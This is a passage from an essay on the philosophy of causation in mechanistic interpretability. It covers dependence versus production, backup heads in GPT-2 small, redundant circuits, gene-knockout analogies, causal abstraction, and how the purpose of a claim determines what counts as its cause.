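Mueller takes from Halpern two sets of conditions under which a chain of dependence from A through B to C holds. The first set requires that one value of A gives B a value that determines C, and that a second value of A, together with the value it gives B, makes C different. The hiker example fails this test because he survives with or without the boulder. The second set requires that A can put B into every possible state and that A affects C only through B. The example fails this test too, because the boulder could hit the hiker directly.

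Mueller expects networks to meet these conditions rarely. Many neurons jointly determine B's value, so A alone seldom fixes it, and every other neuron in B's layer offers a route around B. The first reason is weaker for a single input, because the other neurons then have definite values and each value of A fixes B's. Routes around B remain a problem, since the residual stream carries what A writes past every later component.

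He suggests that chains would hold if B were a bottleneck, such as the whole residual vector after a layer. This seems to need two qualifications. First, attention can bring in information from other tokens, so the bottleneck is the set of streams at all tokens, not just one. Second, A must be able to change the bottleneck enough to change the answer. Suppose the answer stays the same as long as some value in the stream is at least 3, and removing A lowers that value from 5 to 4. The value depends on A, and the answer depends on the value, but the answer doesn't depend on A.

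Mueller also shows what researchers can miss if they keep only components that affect the final output. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues had traced how Pythia 70M continues numbered lists, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit of sparse features combined a mechanism that copies elements from earlier lists with one that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism relied on a feature in layer 3's attention output, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature, so it was unclear how the model had computed it.

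Mueller ran the same search again with one change. He replaced the target, a difference between two logits, with the activity of the layer 3 feature. The new circuit contained features that weren't in the old one:

| Layer | Numbers | Commas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Particular numbers | All commas |
| 1 | Sequences of numbers in any order | Commas in lists of numbers |
| 2 | Increasing sequences | Commas and items in comma-separated number lists |

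This explains how the model builds up to the successor feature and suggests that the feature mainly responds to numbers. However, this is one feature in a small model, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. The early features may also have affected the logits, but too weakly for the original search to keep them. Either way, the search aimed at the output left out steps that the search aimed at the intermediate feature found.

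Mueller therefore recommends reading each connection in a circuit as a claim about two neighbouring components, not about anything further along. He would keep some components that matter only locally, but keeping all of them would soon make the circuit too large to understand. His new circuit also included features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the test data more than they reflect counting. He suggests using more varied data to filter out such features.

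### Dependence, production or both?

Mueller concludes that counterfactual theories are sufficient for interpretability if researchers interpret them correctly. Many rival theories arose because counterfactuals are hard to observe in fields like medicine, but researchers can run them in a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard also take explanation to mean finding what makes a difference, though they assume this rather than defend it. A supporter of the dependence view can still identify the primary cause in a case of preemption by holding the backup fixed, as Halpern does. But Halpern's test doesn't distinguish a component that silences a backup from one that cancels interference it caused.

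A production-only view, like Dowe's, distinguishes the primary from its backup without that device. In a network, however, it could exclude the S-inhibition heads from the causes. An account of the Mary-and-John task that left them out would explain how the model outputs a name but not why it outputs "Mary" rather than "John".

Hall keeps both relations because they are useful for different questions. Dependence is what matters for decisions. Suppose you want only for your team to win, and you know it will win if you stay on the sidelines and will probably lose if you play. You should stay on the sidelines, even though you could help produce a victory only by playing. Explanations can call for either relation. If someone asks what led up to a window breaking, the answer is a producer, such as Suzy's throw. If they ask why it broke even though Billy had set out to stop her, the answer is that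 he tripped, because the breaking depended on his tripping even though the trip didn't help produce it.

Beckers and Vennekens reach a similar view using an example in which an assassin poisons a victim's meal, and the victim dies just before eating a dessert that someone else has also poisoned. The assassin fully caused the death in the sense of producing it, but not at all in the sense that the death depended on what the assassin did. Beckers and Vennekens regard these as answers to different questions, some useful for assigning responsibility and others for reducing the number of murders. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, likewise finds that no existing account fully analyses causation, but that some complement each other.

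Hall defends using two causal relations, even though using one may seem more elegant. He says that it makes sense to look for a single meaning of "cause" first, but that this gives us no reason to think there is one. Using both relations adds especially little burden for networks. We have to say which relation a claim is about, but we don't have to accept any hidden fact about the network, because the functions and recorded values settle every direct and total effect.

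Two relations may still not be enough. Hall describes a version of the bombing in which a second escort would have shot down the enemy if Billy had missed. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and he doesn't produce it either, but many people would still give him some of the credit. They would be much less willing to do so if Suzy's plane had been protected by an invulnerable shield rather than a second escort. The equivalent in a transformer would be a steering head with a backup that takes over the steering. The steering head's direct and total effects would both be zero. Hall tentatively suggests holding fixed the fact that the second escort didn't fire, as Halpern's test does with a silent backup, but isn't sure this solves the problem.

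## What should be called the cause when parts share or back up a signal?

Whether a claim is about dependence or production doesn't settle which parts to name as causes. In the OR gate, a researcher could list A1 and A2 as two causes, treat the pair as one cause, or give each half the credit. A fourth option is to name no cause until someone says what they want to know. The table applies the first three options to the OR gate and to the early preemption network, where B = ReLU(1 − A1) and Y = A1 + B. In both, A1 and the output are 1.

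| What we call the cause | OR gate | Preemption network |
|---|---|---|
| Each component that contributes | A1, and also A2 | A1 |
| The whole set that the output depends on | A1 and A2 together | A1 and B together |
| A graded share (Shapley value) | ½ for A1, ½ for A2 | ½ for A1, ½ for B |

Listing each contributor matches what most people would say about two rocks that hit a window together, and it is the only one of the three options that leaves out the silent backup. It also suits logits, because researchers can record what each head adds to them. But the list doesn't show what removing a component would do. It has the same two entries for an OR gate, which still works if either component is removed, and for an AND gate, which needs both. In a real model, the list also needs a cut-off, since nearly every head writes something in the direction of the answer.

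Calling the whole set the cause restores counterfactual dependence, because removing the whole set changes the output. *Functional Stability and Systems Level Causation* (2022) uses experiments on disabled genes to argue that causes can exist at a higher level for this reason. One problem is that the set includes a backup that did nothing. Another is that there may be no single set. In the earlier example, where 20 heads each add 0.3 to the lead of "red", removing any seven changes the answer, so the answer depends equally on each of the 77,520 possible sets of seven heads.

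Graded shares add up to the total and let researchers rank components without first deciding which ones count as causes. But they are the same for the two networks in the table, and they shrink as the number of copies grows, so a cut-off can discard every member of a large group. The degree of responsibility distinguishes A1 from B, but it also shrinks as copies are added.

The reason to ask about the purpose first is that, as Williams and colleagues point out, no one way of dividing a network is right for every purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise by asking a researcher to fix the questions an explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest average error over those questions, which is a fact about the network and not a matter of taste. The main drawback is that a researcher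 can choose the questions so that a favourite explanation wins. *Dead Salmons* concedes this and asks only that researchers state their choice. We still think asking about the purpose first is the best of the four answers, because each of the others is right for some questions and wrong for others.

### One output or the general mechanism?

Some disagreements about causes come from confusing what caused this output on this input with what role a component has across inputs. Take the preemption network in which A2 feeds the backup, so that B = ReLU(A2 − A1) and Y = A1 + B:

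| Input | A1 | A2 | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sentence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confusing sentence | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The backup supplies three quarters of the output on the confusing sentence, so a description of the network that omits it would give an output of 0.25 instead of 1. The backup therefore belongs in the mechanism, even though it didn't cause the output on the clear sentence.

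Conversely, a component can matter on every input without explaining any particular answer. Yavuz gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right option's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed the lead by at most 1%, because the values hardly varied between questions. The neurons supply something that all the answers rely on, as a fire relies on oxygen. They help explain why the lead is large, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about a particular answer such as Paris.

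The causes of many single outputs, taken together, may not describe the mechanism either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each example of a task. Circuits made of whole components shared most of their parts across examples, but unrelated tasks also had much the same circuits, made up largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

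### Genes that seem to do nothing

Biologists have faced this problem for decades. In a knockout experiment, they disable one gene in a mouse embryo and look for changes in the animal. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell estimated that roughly 30% of knockouts have little or no visible effect, while other estimates are 10–15%.

Mitchell distinguishes two ways an animal could compensate for a missing gene. A copy of the gene could do its work (redundancy), or other genes could change how they interact (reorganisation). She argues that reorganisation violates modularity, the condition that we can disrupt one causal relationship in a system without altering the others. Standard methods of causal inference assume modularity, so she concludes that we need new methods and a new account of causation for complex systems.

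Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, replies that some of these genes have unnoticed effects. Mice without a gene called MC5-R seemed normal in appearance, growth and behaviour until researchers made them swim in an unrelated stress test and saw that they stayed wet longer than other mice. A gland defect made their coats hold nearly twice as much water. A German clinic that examined more than 80 lines of knockout mice in a standard way found unreported changes in 95% of them.

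Boone's other reply is that compensation can be an effect of the intervention, passed on by relationships that haven't changed. In 2005, Swensen and Bean used a toxin to block part of the sodium current that keeps certain brain cells firing in bursts. The cells kept firing because the block changed the shape of their electrical spikes, which roughly halved the opposing potassium current. The potassium current was smaller but still had its usual effect on the cell. Cells from mice that lacked a sodium channel gene also kept firing, but through slower compensation that included growing more calcium channels.

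This reply works even better for neural networks. Ablating a component during a forward pass changes the values that later components take but not the functions they compute, so modularity holds by construction. Mitchell's reorganisation would correspond to training the network again after the removal, which does change those functions. Her worry therefore doesn't count against ablation within a single pass, but it is a reason to doubt that an edit's effects will survive further training.

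### Merging the parts into one variable

Strand and Oftedal, in *Causation and counterfactual dependence in robust biological systems*, suggest using a coarser causal model for such cases. If one variable stands for a gene and its backups together, the organism's trait depends on that variable.

If A1 and A2 in the OR gate both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, we can replace the pair with one variable G, which is 0 if both components are 0 and 1 otherwise. The simplified model is G = X and Y = G. Setting G to 0 means setting both components to 0, so Y falls to 0 and the dependence is back.

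Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a simplification is legitimate. As Geiger and colleagues explain, we divide the network's variables into groups and translate each group's values into the values of one high-level variable. The simplification is valid if, for every allowed intervention i:

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simplified model, τ translates values and ω translates interventions. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simplified model with it. For example, setting A1 to 0 and A2 to 1 gives Y = 1 in the network. That intervention translates to setting G to 1 in the simplified model, which also gives Y = 1. The results also match for the other three combinations of A1 and A2.

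The allowed interventions set whole groups, so setting A1 alone to 0 while A2 goes on copying X has no counterpart in the merged model. Merging therefore makes it impossible to ask what happens when we remove only A1. It also hides which member acted. Suppose we group A1, A2 and B from the last preemption network and let G be A1 + B, leaving G undefined when A1 and B are both 1. If A1 and A2 copy X, the merged model is again G = X and Y = G. So the same model describes both a network with two working components and one with a working component and a silent backup.

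A merged variable with more possible values loses less information. If G is A1 + A2 in the OR gate, it can be 0, 1 or 2, and removing one component lowers it from 2 to 1, although we still can't tell from G which component is missing.

Merging components into one variable can capture a distinction that the network uses. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so each detects a difference in only one direction. The next layer gives both neurons the same weights and responds only to their sum. Together they represent whether the inputs are the same or different, which neither does alone. This suggests that merging redundant components also loses little if everything downstream uses them in the same way. If A1 also feeds another computation, the merged variable hides that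 difference between A1 and the other components.

A merged or simplified model can also identify the wrong component as the cause. The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two variables, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal on the inputs considered, but only one affects the output. An abstraction that treats the other variable as the cause still passes the formal test, and its error appears only on inputs where the two differ. One commenter proposed adding the condition x₁ = x₂ to the explanation. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism. The same could happen with two attention heads whose outputs agree on every test prompt.

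If we may recode a network's variables in any way before grouping them, then under minimal assumptions every network counts as implementing every algorithm for its task. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof of this by Denis Sutter and colleagues. Merging variables to restore dependence is therefore informative only if we restrict which merges we allow.

### Many explanations of one small network

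One network can have a great many explanations that pass strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (whether two inputs differ). The network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits.

They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything outside it deleted, and kept those that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. In a separate search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention.

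| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Perfect matches for the two algorithms | 159, including some for each |

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates.

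Méloux and colleagues didn't measure how much redundancy contributes to their counts of circuits and interpretations, but both counts can be large without it. Suppose a network has one necessary path and six connections that do nothing. A circuit can include or omit each idle connection, which gives 2⁶ = 64 perfect circuits, all built on the same path. A circuit can also have several interpretations without redundancy. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we call every value above 0.5 "true", and an AND gate if we set the cutoff at 1.5. Interpreting the neurons turned 85 circuits into about 45,500 explanations, so most of the total comes from the freedom to label neurons in different ways, not from the number of routes through the network.

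*Dead Salmons*, which shares authors with this work, distinguishes overdetermination from "underspecification", where the evidence fits many descriptions. It recommends more interventions for overdetermination and allowing fewer kinds of description for underspecification. If we only check that a circuit reproduces the OR gate's normal outputs, then A1 alone, A2 alone and the pair all pass. If we then set X to 0 but force A1 to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only A2 outputs 0 and fails. Forcing A2 to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A1, which leaves the pair.

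The same test also keeps both A1 and A2 in the preemption network, because either one can raise the output when the other is 0. This is correct for the general mechanism, but it doesn't show that A2 caused the output when X was 1.

Larger models have many circuits for a related reason. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that circuits with little overlap can each reproduce a task, because different selections from a large number of contributions can add up to nearly the same total, and the answer's lead is larger than the remaining difference. The redundancy comes from addition and a margin, as it did with the heads that favoured "red". But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the competing circuits it compared had functions that were not interchangeable.

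### Are components the wrong level?

If many sets of components can do a job, perhaps we shouldn't explain the job by its components at all. Philosophers call this the argument from multiple realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1960s that a mental state such as pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state if many kinds of physical state can realise it. For GPT-2 small, the real explanation of "Mary" would be an algorithm that finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other, and which heads carry it out would be a detail. Ross, in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, supports a version of this worry and links multiple realisation to a kind of causal complexity, common in biology, that makes reductive explanation difficult.

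The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* records two replies that also apply to networks. One is that different parts that perform the same function may have something in common. Name movers and their backups, for example, both copy names. The other is that an explanation in terms of parts may not require one kind of part for each function. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* also rejects the inference that, because different brain circuits can perform the same computation, mechanisms explain little in neuroscience.

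Miłkowski argues in *Computation and Multiple Realizability* that whether something counts as multiple realisation depends on our interests. The name movers and backup heads realise the same function if we care only that they raise the logit of "Mary", but different functions if we care about how each responds when the other is missing.

The argument is strongest against general claims, because the algorithm is a better guide than a list of heads to what a second model, trained from a different starting point, would do. But a particular run has only one set of recorded values, and these show what each head wrote in that run even if other routes were possible. Editing an algorithm also requires changing particular weights or activations.

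### How the purpose changes the answer

The Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small shows why one list of causes can't serve every purpose. The averages below come from experiments by Gong and colleagues, in which the intact model's logit for the right name was 2.57 higher than its logit for the wrong one.

| Claim | What the averages show | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The name movers produced this "Mary" | They contribute 2.52 to the lead, and the backups 0.57 | Contributions recorded on that sentence, and a removal with the backups held at their intact values |
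| Deleting the name movers will change the answers | The lead falls only to 2.29 | The same edit, with later components free to respond, on the prompts where people will use the model |
| Deleting the name movers removes the ability to choose the right name | The lead is still about 1.3 even without the backups | Removal of all known routes, a new search for backups, varied prompts, and retraining if the claim covers it |

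For the first claim, the name movers are the main cause and the backups contribute little, though we can't establish this for a particular sentence from averages.

The second claim depends only on the total effect of the edit, not on how credit is divided among the heads or why the drop is small. A researcher who relied instead on the name movers' contribution of 2.52 would expect the lead almost to vanish. But the total effect predicts the result of this edit only, and deleting the backups as well does much more damage.

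The third claim, that no route remains, is the hardest to support because the relevant cause is now every set of components that could produce the answer, including those that were inactive in every run so far. A drop in accuracy on one set of prompts isn't enough, just as tests on dry mice weren't enough to show that MC5-R did nothing. Researchers can't test every combination, so they should state which removals, prompts and retraining they tried, and limit the claim to those.

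The purpose also determines how many missed causes we can tolerate. Mueller anticipates the objection that missing a few is acceptable when there are too many combinations to search. He replies that this is a bad general policy because the missed causes could be a biased sample. He allows that for editing or pruning, it may be enough to find the components that directly affect the output. We would accept that only if researchers also test the finished edit as a whole. Finding only these components is not enough to show that a model has lost an ability, since one missed backup can make that claim false.
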